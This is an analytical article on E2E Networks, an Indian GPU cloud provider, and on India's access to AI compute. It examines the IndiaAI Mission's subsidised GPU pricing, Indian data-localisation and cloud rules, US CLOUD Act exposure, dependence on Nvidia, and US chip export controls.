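# E2E Networks and India's access to AI compute

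## E2E Networks and India's subsidised GPU programme

E2E Networks is a cloud company in New Delhi that rents out computing power, mainly GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. Its shares trade on India's two main stock exchanges. It supplies GPUs to model builders under the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's Rs 10,372 crore AI programme, which pays part of the cost of GPU time for approved users. (A crore is ten million. At late-2026 exchange rates, Rs 1 crore is roughly $108,000.) In a February 2026 press release, E2E Networks (2026) called itself one of India's leading "hyperscalers", a word most people reserve for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But its managing director, Tarun Dua, told analysts in E2E Networks' *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that the company was "pretty small in terms of size and volume".

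E2E is small, but it has to disclose its large orders, deliveries and revenue, which unlisted rivals can keep private. Those figures bear on three claims about Indian compute. The first is that Indian-owned clouds give India control over its AI. Dua made this case in E2E Networks' *Q2 & H1 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), arguing that an Indian firm owns the machines, the data centres are in India, and the software is either the firm's own or open-source. Sceptics reply with the second claim, that India still depends on Nvidia for the chips and on the US government for permission to buy them. The third is that subsidised GPUs can support Indian models at frontier scale, meaning models trained with about as much compute as the most capable ones of the day. Sovereign AI is AI that a country or organisation can run and control without another's permission, and much of the dispute is over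 how much of the supply chain that control has to cover.

### The company and Larsen & Toubro

E2E started in 2009 by selling ordinary server capacity and has worked with Nvidia on GPUs since 2019. Much of the outside money for its expansion came from Larsen & Toubro (L&T), the Indian engineering conglomerate. On a January 2025 call, Dua reported a round of more than Rs 1,000 crore from L&T, according to AlphaStreet's *E2E Networks Ltd (E2E) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). E2E's share issues over 2024 totalled about Rs 1,485 crore.

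L&T is also E2E's landlord. E2E rents all its data centre space from other companies, and its newest GPUs are in L&T's Vyoma data centre in Chennai, according to Arihant Capital's *E2E Networks soars on NVIDIA-backed Blackwell AI infrastructure buildout* (2026). L&T buys computing time from E2E as well. Under the memorandum that E2E Networks announced in February 2026, E2E would also sell time on L&T's own GPUs through its software platform, if the two companies reach definitive agreements. Dua describes all of these dealings as arm's length.

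### How many GPUs E2E has

In January 2025 Dua said E2E had nearly 700 H100s, 256 H200s and about 700 GPUs of other types, or about 1,650 in total. By November 2025, after a new site had opened in Chennai, he put the total at more than 3,900. The H100 and H200 are from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 are from its successor, Blackwell.

E2E Networks next added Blackwell GPUs, but slowly. The first 1,024 B200s had reached Chennai by January 2026. In E2E Networks' *Q3 FY '26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Nitin Jain, put their cost at Rs 600 to 650 crore. Loans from Axis Bank and HDFC Bank covered part of it. Dua hoped to have the cluster running by the end of March, but it went live in May, according to E2E Networks' *E2E goes live with next-generation NVIDIA B200 cluster* (2026). This took the fleet to about 5,100 GPUs, and it remained there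 at the end of September.

In E2E Networks' *Q4 & FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held in April, an analyst asked whether the utilisation rate of about 80% applied to a capacity base of 3,900. Dua agreed, then added that this was "CPU, GPU, storage, all capacities put together". If he meant the 3,900, E2E had fewer GPUs than it had been telling investors. When another analyst raised the point in July, Jain replied that nearly 5,100 GPUs were live, but did not address the older number.

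The arithmetic supports the company's account. Subtracting 1,024 B200s from 5,100 GPUs leaves about 4,080, which is close enough to "more than 3,900" if E2E also made some smaller purchases. Nearly 3,000 of them are Hoppers, according to Quartr's *E2E Networks (E2E) Q1 26/27 earnings summary* (2026). Earlier on the April call, Dua had given the 80% as a rate for the entire infrastructure, "not just GPUs", so his later remark probably described the rate, not the count. These figures agree with each other, but they all come from E2E, and nobody outside the company has published a count.

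It is unclear whether E2E has deployed a second batch of 1,024 B200s. The company was close to ordering 2,048 of the chips in November 2025. In both April and July 2026, Dua expected the second half in a couple of months. By October management was promising deployment within the quarter, according to Quartr's *E2E Networks Q2 26/27 earnings summary* (2026). On 3 November, *E2E Networks Launches Blaze AI Inference Service* (Hart, 2026) still described a single Blackwell cluster of 1,024 GPUs, with B300 systems on the way. No later announcement appears to report the second batch in service, so the safe figure for working B200s is 1,024.

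E2E's revenue has grown faster than its GPU fleet. In July to September 2026, the second quarter of FY27, E2E took in Rs 223.8 crore and made a profit of Rs 72.7 crore, according to Free Press Journal's *E2E Networks Q2 FY27 revenue jumps to ₹2,238 Mn*. In the same quarter a year earlier, it took in Rs 43.8 crore and made a loss. It also made a loss in FY26 as a whole, which ended in March 2026, on revenue of Rs 245.6 crore. E2E has since signed a binding term sheet to supply Blackwell GPUs to an Indian "sovereign AI company" that it has not named. The deal is worth about Rs 1,000 crore and runs to June 2029.

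Dua put the government's IndiaAI programme at 20 or 21% of E2E's quarterly revenue in July 2026. Customers abroad brought in about 37%, and they are still signing contracts. In *E2E Networks Bags ₹136 Crore International Order*, Yadav reported a three-year contract with a foreign model developer in November.

### How the scheme sets a price

For this part of the programme, the government rents GPUs from companies that already own them or can get them. It invites bids, priced per GPU per hour, for each type of GPU and each length of contract. The lowest bid becomes the L1 price for that type, and other bidders may then match it and join the scheme on the same terms. The government "empanels" the firms that qualify, approving each to supply a stated number of GPUs, which need not be installed or in use. Start-ups and research groups apply to IndiaAI for GPU time, IndiaAI assigns them to an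 empanelled provider, and the state pays part of the bill.

Two of these steps, the matching rule and the state's share, have little documentation. The price annexure that PIB, the government's press office, issued in January 2025 lists the winning bids but omits both. Press accounts usually put the state's share at up to 40%, which is best treated as a reported ceiling. One of E2E's own contracts provides better evidence for the matching rule.

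E2E made the lowest 12-month bid in six of the annexure's 30 categories. The table has a selection, in rupees per hour.

| GPU and unit | Lowest bidder | Bid | Bid per GPU | Listed market price | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM, one | E2E | 130 | 130 | 352.50 | 63% |
| Nvidia H100 SXM, eight | E2E | 1,040 | 130 | 10,264.61 | 90% |
| Nvidia H200 SXM, one | NxtGen | 100 | 100 | 472.50 | 79% |
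| Nvidia H200 SXM, eight | NxtGen | 785 | 98.125 | 5,031.75 | 84% |
| Nvidia A100 80 GB, one | E2E | 90 | 90 | 123 | 27% |
| Nvidia L4, one | E2E | 25 | 25 | 174.65 | 86% |
| AMD MI300X, one | CtrlS | 185 | 185 | 297.57 | 38% |

The price a user pays reflects two discounts, one from the provider and one from the state. For a single H100 SXM, the version Nvidia builds for large servers, E2E bid Rs 130 an hour for a 12-month term, 63% below a listed market price of Rs 352.50. E2E bears that discount. The state subsidy then applies to the bid. At the full 40%, the state would pay Rs 52 and the user Rs 78, so E2E would still receive Rs 130. The user would pay 22% of the listed price, but public money would cover only Rs 52 of the Rs 274.50 difference.

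The first discount is also less reliable than it looks. E2E bid the same Rs 130 per GPU whether the customer took one H100 or eight. But the annexure's market price for eight is Rs 1,283 each, more than three and a half times the price listed for one, so the discount rises from 63% to 90%. The bids are real offers, but the market prices are a poor guide to what users would have paid elsewhere, and any claim about how far the programme has cut prices has the same weakness.

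Rates are lower for longer commitments. For the same H100, E2E quoted a rate of Rs 170 on demand, Rs 149 with a one-month commitment, Rs 139 with a six-month commitment and Rs 130 with a twelve-month commitment.

### The Gan AI and Gnani AI orders

E2E won two large orders from the programme in 2025, both for companies that are training language models. The smaller one shows how the pricing works in practice. According to IIFL Capital's *E2E Networks Wins ₹88 Crore GPU Infrastructure Contract from IndiaAI* (2025), E2E was to give Gan AI 1,024 H200 SXM GPUs for 12 months, on a single high-speed network, for Rs 88.02 crore. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

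1,024 GPUs × 8,760 hours = 8,970,240 GPU-hours

8,970,240 GPU-hours × Rs 98.125 = Rs 88.02 crore

E2E's H200 rate of Rs 98.125 is exactly one eighth of the Rs 785 that its rival NxtGen had bid for a unit of eight H200s. E2E evidently matched that bid, which is the best available confirmation that the matching rule operates as described. Matching meant supplying the H200 for about a quarter less than E2E had bid for the H100, an older chip with less memory. When an analyst remarked in November 2025 that the IndiaAI work seemed to pay poorly, Dua declined to discuss margins until the work was running.

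The Rs 88.02 crore is the full value of the order. The announcement doesn't include how IndiaAI and Gan AI divide the cost, but a 40% state share would be about Rs 35 crore.

The Gnani AI order is larger. Capital Market's *E2E Networks jumps after receiving order worth Rs 177-cr from MeitY* (2025) reported it as 12,994,560 GPU-hours over 360 days, on a mixture of H100s and H200s, for about Rs 177 crore. That is equivalent to 1,504 GPUs running continuously, at an average of about Rs 136 per GPU-hour.

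That average is higher than both 12-month L1 rates, Rs 130 for the H100 and Rs 98.125 for the H200, so no mixture of the two can produce it. E2E has not disclosed the split, but even if every GPU were an H100, the bill would be only Rs 169 crore. Perhaps 360 days falls short of a 12-month term and the six-month rates apply, which are Rs 139 for the H100 and about Rs 118 for the H200. In that case, about 1,300 of the 1,504 GPUs would have to be H100s. Or perhaps the Rs 177 crore includes India's 18% tax on services, which would require about 800 H100s. But E2E's entry in the official list of suppliers has only 716 H100s, too few for either explanation. A separate charge, such as one for storage, might account for the difference. For now, the Gnani AI figure is poor evidence of the price of either chip, though it is good evidence of the size of the order.

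Together the two orders cover 2,528 GPUs and are worth Rs 265 crore, more than E2E's revenue for FY26. They started late. The Gan AI contract of August 2025 called for immediate allocation, but neither order was live when E2E spoke to analysts in November. According to E2E's December filing, *Status Update of Order Received from IndiaAI Mission* (2025), the Gnani AI work was under way and due to be complete by mid-January. In January Dua moved the date for most of the capacity to the end of that month, and in April he conceded that the users had not yet scaled up fully. IndiaAI's latest documents change payment from quarterly to monthly, which matters to E2E because it borrows to buy its chips.

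### E2E's share of the programme

IndiaAI's undated list of empanelled suppliers has 14 providers and 45,081 chips, most of them Nvidia's. E2E is fifth, with 3,401 chips, or 7.5% of the total: 2,304 H200s, 716 H100s, 176 A100s, 104 L4s and 101 L40S. Yotta, the largest provider, has 17,408, nearly two-fifths of the total. Two of the others ahead of E2E, Ishan Infotech and Sify, offer capacity from Google Cloud.

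Whether the listed GPUs exist matters more here than how the providers rank. E2E listed 3,020 Hoppers and had deployed "nearly 3,000" by mid-2026, so it seems to have offered the programme almost its whole Hopper fleet. The two orders alone would take up three-quarters of its listed total. CMS Computers and Orient Technologies each list exactly 700 H100s and the same 300 Amazon chips, which look more like the most a reseller could obtain than a count of installed hardware. The figure of 45,081 for India's public supply of GPUs therefore combines installed chips with chips that resellers may not yet have had.

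The list also includes 8,192 B200s, all Yotta's. E2E's B200s are not on it, although Dua expected in January 2026 that most of E2E's new Blackwell capacity would go to the Mission. Bids for a further round of about 15,000 GPUs were due that month.

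## The case for an Indian-owned cloud: data location and control

Dua gave his fullest version of the argument at the start of the July 2026 earnings call, according to the transcript E2E Networks filed. He said customers can use the leading AI models only through an API, which sends their requests to machines run by someone else. He argued that these customers are renting the model and could lose access for political reasons, or because the company that owns it decides their use is illegitimate and closes their account. He said running a model on E2E's machines removes the risk of "someone sitting a couple of thousand miles away and judging you".

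His alternative depends on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The customer runs one on E2E's GPUs, manages it through E2E's software, and adds an agent framework, the code that lets a model plan steps and use tools. The customer then decides how to deploy and fine-tune the model, what data it can access, and what it should retain or forget. This assumes that open models are good enough, and Dua told analysts that they were very close to the frontier. That is probably fair for many business uses, but the best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading closed ones, and a customer who needs the strongest model has to rent access to a closed one.

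When the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it promised domestic capacity that would secure India's "tech sovereignty". Dua's offer of sovereignty for E2E's customers was narrower. More than a third of E2E's revenue comes from customers abroad, for whom E2E is itself a distant foreign operator.

Most of the control that Dua described comes from the open weights, whoever owns the cloud. A customer could rent GPUs in a US company's Indian data centre, load the same model, and fine-tune it the same way. So the case for Indian ownership depends on what it adds to that arrangement. "Sovereignty" can refer to where the data is, whose law binds the operator, or who can switch the service off, and what Indian ownership adds differs for each.

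### Where the data is

Indian ownership offers no advantage on data location alone, because foreign-owned clouds can also store data in India. E2E offers storage in Delhi and Chennai, according to E2E Networks' *MeitY Empanelled Cloud Service Provider*, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has regions in Mumbai and Hyderabad.

The American companies are also building much faster. In late 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion over four years for cloud and AI in India. Amazon promised more than $35 billion by 2030, though that covers all its Indian businesses, including retail. Google's figure alone is more than 90 times what E2E raised by issuing shares in 2024. The money may arrive late or not at all, but customers are unlikely to turn to E2E because of a shortage of foreign-owned data centres in India.

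Data localisation rules require certain data to be stored or processed inside the country. They would favour E2E over American cloud providers only if they also restricted who could own the provider, and none of the main Indian rules does.

India's strictest data-location rule covers payments. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) gave payment operators six months to store all their payment data "only in India", with an exception for the foreign leg of a cross-border transaction. The central bank said it wanted unfettered access to the records for supervision. The rule set no condition on who owns the storage.

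The Reserve Bank of India's rule on payment data did not require the computing to happen in India. The bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) allow operators to process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy and bring the data back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. That weakens the rule as a reason to rent Indian GPUs, which process data and don't store it for long. A fraud check during a payment could apparently run on a GPU in Singapore, but training a model there on the same records for several weeks would break the deadline.

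The general privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, is looser. Section 16 lets companies send personal data to any country that the government has not restricted, though stricter laws, such as the payments rule, still apply. The Act also exempts data about people outside India that an Indian firm processes under a contract with a foreign client, so the transfer limits should have little effect on E2E's export business.

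The IT ministry (MeitY) has since written the detailed rules. Rule 15 of MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) permits transfers abroad, but lets the government set conditions on making the data available to a foreign state or to bodies under its control. Rule 13(4) is stricter for "significant data fiduciaries", organisations that the government singles out on grounds such as the volume and sensitivity of the data they handle. They will have to keep in India any personal data that the government specifies on a committee's advice, along with the traffic data about its movement. If the government specifies a broad range of data, a lot of AI work could move to India. But section 16 takes effect only on 13 May 2027, according to DPDP Wiki's *Section 16*, and both rules start then too.

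Government data comes under a scheme for approving cloud providers that is separate from the IndiaAI list of GPU suppliers. MeitY's *Inviting Application for Empanelment of Cloud Service Offerings of Cloud Service Providers* (2020) describes the process. A provider submits details of its services, MeitY checks the paperwork, and STQC, a government testing body, audits the data centres, then re-audits them every year. For the most protected type of cloud, the provider must keep government servers, storage and networks physically separate from those of other customers. Departments that buy cloud services directly may use only approved providers, according to Mondaq (2022).

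Cloud providers seeking government approval must guarantee that services and data will reside in India, according to government guidelines quoted in NDTV's *Government IT data on cloud must be stored within India says MeitY*. They don't have to be Indian-owned. Amazon's Indian subsidiary became the first global provider to win full approval in 2017, and both of its Indian regions now have it, according to AWS. E2E has the same approval, so both companies can compete for government work.

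| Rule | Must the data be in India? | Must the operator be Indian-owned? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment data rule, 2018 | Storage, yes; processing can happen abroad for up to a day | No |
| Data protection Act, section 16 (from May 2027) | No, unless the government restricts a country | No |
| Data protection rule 13(4) (from May 2027) | Only data that the government specifies, for the organisations it singles out | No |
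| Government cloud approval | Yes | No |

### Whose law binds the operator

A cloud provider's ownership matters mainly because of the US CLOUD Act of 2018. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and the dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question by passing the Act. It requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. A US court can therefore order Amazon to produce a customer's files stored in Mumbai.

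To use this power, investigators need a warrant or other legal process for particular data, and the provider can ask the court to consider a conflict with foreign law. Customers can also encrypt stored files and keep the keys themselves, so the provider has little of use to disclose. Encryption helps less with AI, because a model generally has to work on decrypted data.

Indian cloud companies use this argument to sell their services. ESDS's *Why MeitY Empanelment Is Key to Sovereign Cloud in India?* warns buyers that providers with foreign headquarters are subject to foreign law and can face data requests from abroad. ESDS is right about the law, though it competes for the same government contracts and so has an incentive to exaggerate the risk.

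To be approved to store Indian government data, cloud providers must give a legal undertaking that the data will stay in India and that no legal framework outside Indian law will apply to the cloud's operation. The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, described these terms to Parliament around the end of 2022, as reported in *MeitY empanelled cloud service offerings used for storage of government data*.

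A US company can keep the first half of that promise but can't guarantee the second, because no contract with the Indian government releases it from US criminal procedure. If a US court ordered the company to disclose data, the promise might give India grounds to punish it afterwards but wouldn't prevent the disclosure. Amazon, for example, describes its company with the Indian approval as a reseller of AWS services, which suggests that another part of the group controls the underlying systems.

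An Indian-owned cloud with no American presence is much harder for a US court to reach. E2E fits that description less well than it did a year ago. It had no subsidiaries on 31 March 2026, according to its annual results filed in April (E2E Networks, 2026). By the July call, it had set up a company in Delaware, which Dua said would sell to international customers, manage alliances and service clients outside India.

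The Delaware subsidiary is clearly within US jurisdiction, but it is less clear what data it controls. If its staff can open customers' accounts to fix problems, a court could well decide that it controls the data in them, even if the servers are in Chennai. The case that it controls the data is weaker if it only signs contracts and passes the technical work to its Indian parent. US courts can sometimes assert jurisdiction over a foreign parent that does enough business in the United States, and E2E was selling abroad before the subsidiary existed.

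The subsidiary probably adds to E2E's exposure, mostly for the foreign customers it was set up to serve. E2E's position still differs from Amazon's, because Amazon's parent company is American. E2E could protect its Indian customers by denying the subsidiary any access to their systems, but Dua didn't tell analysts whether it had done so.

Indian ownership gives a bank worried about American investigators a reason to prefer E2E, but it offers no protection from the Indian state. Rule 23 of the data protection rules, which also takes effect in May 2027, will let the government demand information from online intermediaries and companies that handle personal data. The government will be able to forbid them from telling the people affected if disclosure would harm national security or sovereignty.

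### Who can switch the service off

Dua's fear that a foreign company could cut off an Indian customer has a precedent. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Indian law had not required the suspension. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

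The case supports arguments on both sides. An Indian company lost access to its email because of a decision in Brussels that did not bind it, and keeping the data in India would not have prevented that. But Microsoft has a large Indian business to protect, and the interruption was short. A customer running an open-weight model can also protect itself by keeping a copy of the model and moving to another provider, though finding enough available GPUs at short notice might take longer than moving the files.

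E2E can also close accounts, but an Indian customer gains an operator whose managers, machines and main legal obligations are in India, and which has less reason to enforce another government's sanctions. I think this is the strongest part of the case for Indian ownership, though it depends on how little E2E itself needs from abroad.

E2E Networks' *Investor Presentation Q3FY26* (2026) advertises a sovereign cloud platform with "minimal foreign software compliance requirements". Fewer foreign licences would mean fewer outside companies able to withdraw something the service needs. But E2E Networks says its Blackwell cluster uses Nvidia's enterprise software as well as Nvidia's chips, so the cluster still depends on a foreign company for both.

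### Foreign models on an Indian cloud

The models are mostly foreign too. On 2 November 2026 E2E launched Blaze, a service that runs open-weight models on its Blackwell GPUs and charges by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. Hart lists Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma and the Chinese model DeepSeek among those on offer. E2E is pitching the service to banks, hospitals and public bodies that need to keep their data in India. An Indian bank using it could avoid American servers but still rely on an American or Chinese model.

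Blaze is also an API. E2E chooses the models, runs them and can close a customer's account. This is the arrangement Dua warned about in July, except that an Indian company is in charge. Customers who want the control he described have to use TIR, E2E's platform for running and training their own models. Blaze customers can still switch providers more easily than users of a closed model, because other providers can host the same weights. Blaze also follows the format of OpenAI's interface, so moving to another service that does the same should require few changes to their code.

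The foreign origin of the weights is less of a threat than it may look. DeepSeek has no practical way to recall or disable a copy already on a server in Chennai. A licence can restrict what a business may lawfully do with a model, but it wouldn't stop the model from running. E2E's customers do depend on foreign developers for new releases. If those developers stopped publishing weights, customers would keep the models they had, but those models would fall behind within months. Customers also have limited ways to check how a developer trained a model, though they can change some of its behaviour by fine-tuning it.

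Indian model builders face the same pressure. Sarvam, an Indian AI company, trains its own models from scratch in India (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*). By November, it was also offering Chinese models (Bordoloi, 2026, *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*).

Indian alternatives exist for some uses. Soket AI and ZenteiQ, two start-ups backed by the IndiaAI Mission, released models in November for coding, mathematics, science and research, according to Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026). Both companies' models can run "air-gapped", on machines with no connection to outside networks. This protects a customer better against a switch-off than any cloud can, including E2E's, if the customer can afford to buy and run its own machines.

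## The case that dependence remains: Nvidia and US export policy

Even an air-gapped model needs chips, and every chip in the IndiaAI programme comes from an American company. Sceptics of the sovereign cloud can accept that customers gain control by running open-weight models on an Indian operator's machines, but they object that filling an Indian-owned cloud with US-designed GPUs moves the point of foreign control from the service to the hardware supply. Microsoft could suspend Nayara's services because it ran them. No American company runs E2E's cloud, but Nvidia can refuse to sell E2E the GPUs for its next cluster, and the US government can forbid the sale.

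In January 2025, the United States issued a rule restricting chip exports. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry body, warned in India Seatrade News' *US tightens chip exports* that limits on chip imports could slow India's AI projects, particularly those of start-ups and academics.

### Who makes the chips

All 3,401 chips that E2E has offered to the IndiaAI Mission are Nvidia's. IndiaAI's supplier list also shows who makes the rest of the programme's 45,081 chips.

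| Maker | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 36,861 | 81.8% |
| Google | 5,548 | 12.3% |
| AMD | 1,224 | 2.7% |
| Amazon | 1,200 | 2.7% |
| Intel | 248 | 0.6% |

Google's chips make up 12% of the list, but they are a poor alternative to Nvidia's. The programme offers them only through Google Cloud, so a start-up that chose them would still depend on an American company. Excluding Google's chips, Nvidia's share of the list is 93%.

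Building servers in India doesn't change who designs the chips. In *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Puri describes systems that the Indian company Netweb manufactures under the government's "Make in India" scheme. Each has four Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and two Nvidia CPUs.

### Nvidia's designs and software

E2E built its B200 cluster to Nvidia's Certified Reference Architecture, a blueprint that covers the servers and the network between them. The network uses InfiniBand, which is also an Nvidia product line. E2E says this gives customers a tested configuration instead of "an infrastructure science experiment". Following Nvidia's blueprint is reasonable for a company with about 5,000 GPUs, since a mistake in its own design could leave very expensive chips idle. In the same announcement, E2E calls the platform "sovereign by design", on the grounds that the work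 and the data stay in India.

In July 2026 an analyst asked Dua how E2E would add other makers' chips to its TIR platform if customers wanted them. He replied that E2E kept incorporating Nvidia's "opinion and advice" and its open-source software, but would happily support any supplier's hardware. He described E2E as "quite vendor-neutral in that respect", according to the company's transcript.

Dua may well be willing to buy from other chipmakers, but the expansion plans he has described to analysts are for B200s, B300s, GB300s and Vera Rubin, all Nvidia products. On the April call, he also gave a good reason why customers rarely switch chips. Testing and debugging AI work on a new chipset is "a whole other set of expenses", he said, according to E2E Networks' transcript, and customers avoid it if their present GPU does the job. He was explaining why older GPUs hold their value, but a customer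 moving from Nvidia to AMD would face the same costs, and probably higher ones, because much AI software is written for Nvidia's chips first.

Some of E2E's customers depend on Nvidia for more than chips. Gnani AI, which placed the larger of E2E's two IndiaAI orders, is building a 14-billion-parameter speech model on Nvidia's Nemotron speech models, with Nvidia's data and software libraries, according to Puri. Most of this dependence is less worrying than dependence on the hardware, because Gnani can keep the open models and code it has downloaded. Nvidia's enterprise software comes under a commercial licence, so Nvidia has more control over whether customers can keep using it.

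### The B200 delay

E2E's first 1,024 B200s had reached Chennai by January 2026 but did not go live until May. In April an analyst asked whether E2E was having procurement trouble with Nvidia. Dua blamed global supply chains, which he said had been "impacted somewhat". He added that one missing component can hold up an entire deployment, but didn't name the component.

He also didn't mention export licences, and E2E had no obvious need for one under US policy at the time. The delay is therefore evidence that E2E depends on a long supply chain, but not much evidence that it depends on US export policy. The delay still mattered to E2E, whose loans stood at about Rs 450 crore in July. The chief financial officer expected them to rise with the second batch.

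### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The US government came close to rationing India's GPUs in 2025. On 13 January, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, and the rule shut out China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. India was in the middle group, along with most of the world.

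A buyer in the middle group would normally have needed a licence, and its chips would have counted towards a national allocation. Each country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. BIS would generally have approved applications until a country used up its allocation, then refused them.

Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using any of the national allocation.

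Large companies could instead apply for approval as "validated end users". A company with its headquarters in the United States or an allied country could get one approval covering data centres in most of the world. An Indian company had to apply country by country, and its approval came with a ceiling. In India Seatrade News, Chandak put the ceiling at 100,000 units in 2025, rising to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 by 2027. The ceiling applied to each approved company, though he described it as a limit for India. India's potential supply was therefore larger than these figures, but its companies would still have needed US approval to get it.

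On 22 January 2025, nine days after the rule came out, an investor asked Dua what it would mean for E2E. He expected no immediate impact, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. He said the rule was more than a quarter away from taking effect, and India was not yet buying enough to reach the limits. He also cited the exemption for users of up to 1,700 GPUs, and said American companies' chips in India might not count toward the limits either. He admitted that E2E had not fully studied the exceptions, and suggested assessing the impact in about two years.

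Dua was right about the timing. BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. But the rule's annual exemption would not have covered E2E for long. Dua counted 256 H200s in January 2025, and E2E later offered the IndiaAI Mission 2,304. Importing the extra 2,048 in a single year would have put E2E over the exempt amount, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 32.4 million.

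The exemption would have covered 1,700 H100s a year but only 747 of the newer Blackwell B200s, so E2E's first Blackwell cluster would have needed a licence unless the company spread the imports over two calendar years.

### How much of India's allocation the GPUs would have used

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 SXM performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,824 (989 × 16). The H200 has more memory but the same computing speed, so its TPP is the same. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

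For the Hopper GPUs on E2E's entry in the IndiaAI list:

3,020 × 15,824 = 47.8 million TPP, or 6% of 790 million

For the whole programme's Hopper GPUs and B200s:

24,412 × 15,824 = 386.3 million TPP

8,192 × 36,000 = 294.9 million TPP

Total = 681.2 million TPP, or 86% of 790 million

The AMD and Google chips on the list would add roughly 107 million TPP at their makers' published speeds, bringing the total to almost exactly the full allocation.

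These percentages compare the size of the programme with the size of the limit, but they don't show how many chips India would have been allowed to import. Empanelled chips don't have to be in India, and those that arrived before the rule applied would not have counted towards the limit. Exempt orders and imports by approved companies would not have counted either, and Google would almost certainly have imported its chips as an approved company.

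Still, the allocation was small relative to India's plans. Yotta's H100s and B200s on the IndiaAI list would have used 54% of it. Puri also describes a Yotta cloud with more than 20,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, a later type than the B200. Even at the B200's rating, 20,000 GPUs would come to 720 million TPP, or 91% of the allocation. Yotta would have had to seek approval as a company, or India would have had to negotiate a larger share.

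### The rule's withdrawal and what replaced it

The Trump administration dropped the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, just before exporters had to start complying. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal repeal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. When reports in 2026 suggested that the old system might return, the Commerce Department called it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

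The formal repeal took another 18 months. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) still described a policy of not enforcing the licence requirement. The policy did not cover chips for companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. E2E's first B200s therefore arrived while the requirement was still formally in effect but BIS chose not to enforce it.

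The present rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It removes most of the diffusion rule, including the country allocations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries that Washington considers security risks, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. India is not on either list, so as of December 2026 an ordinary sale of Nvidia GPUs to an Indian-owned company such as E2E needs no US licence. On paper, India's position is firmer than it was a year ago.

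But the rule also restricts what data centres anywhere can do with the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. BIS (2026) says the purpose is to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around the limits on physical shipments by renting chips remotely.

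12 million TPP is about 758 H100s or 333 B200s, so a single Chinese customer renting a third of E2E's Blackwell cluster would exceed the threshold. The rule adds together the capacity of data centres that operate as one system, so E2E might not be able to stay under the threshold by splitting the customer's workload between Delhi and Chennai. The rule also covers changes of use after the original sale and American chips inside foreign-made servers, which would include Netweb's.

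Nothing E2E has disclosed suggests that it has a Chinese customer of this size. But it earns much of its revenue abroad and rarely names its foreign customers, and anyone selling it Nvidia chips now has a legal reason to ask who they are. E2E offers customers a way to use AI without a distant company judging how they use it, but US law now limits which customers E2E can serve at scale.

### India has been able to buy so far

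One objection is that US export policy hasn't stopped India from adding AI compute. E2E's fleet more than tripled between January 2025 and the middle of 2026, a period that included a change of US president and the withdrawal of a rule that would have capped imports. Nvidia publicly promotes its work with E2E, Yotta and L&T. E2E's known delays have a commercial explanation, and the company hasn't reported being refused a licence.

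Diplomacy has favoured India too. In February 2026 the US and India announced a framework for an interim trade deal. In their joint statement, they promised to greatly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs. That month India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Neither commitment guarantees that Indian buyers will remain free of licence requirements.

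Singapore's experience suggests that membership of Pax Silica may not protect India from US export controls. Singapore joined before India, but the November rule still imposed a licence requirement on it. Its government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it was discussing the details with US authorities, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*. BIS published the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Within ten days of the announcement, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to a report cited by Gupta (2026), in *Nvidia halts chip shipments to four Southeast Asian countries*.

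The United States chose the five countries because it saw a high risk that buyers there would divert chips to unauthorised users, according to IANS's *US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). India also carries some of that risk. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that a drug company in Mumbai had exported more than a thousand high-end Dell AI servers to Russia.

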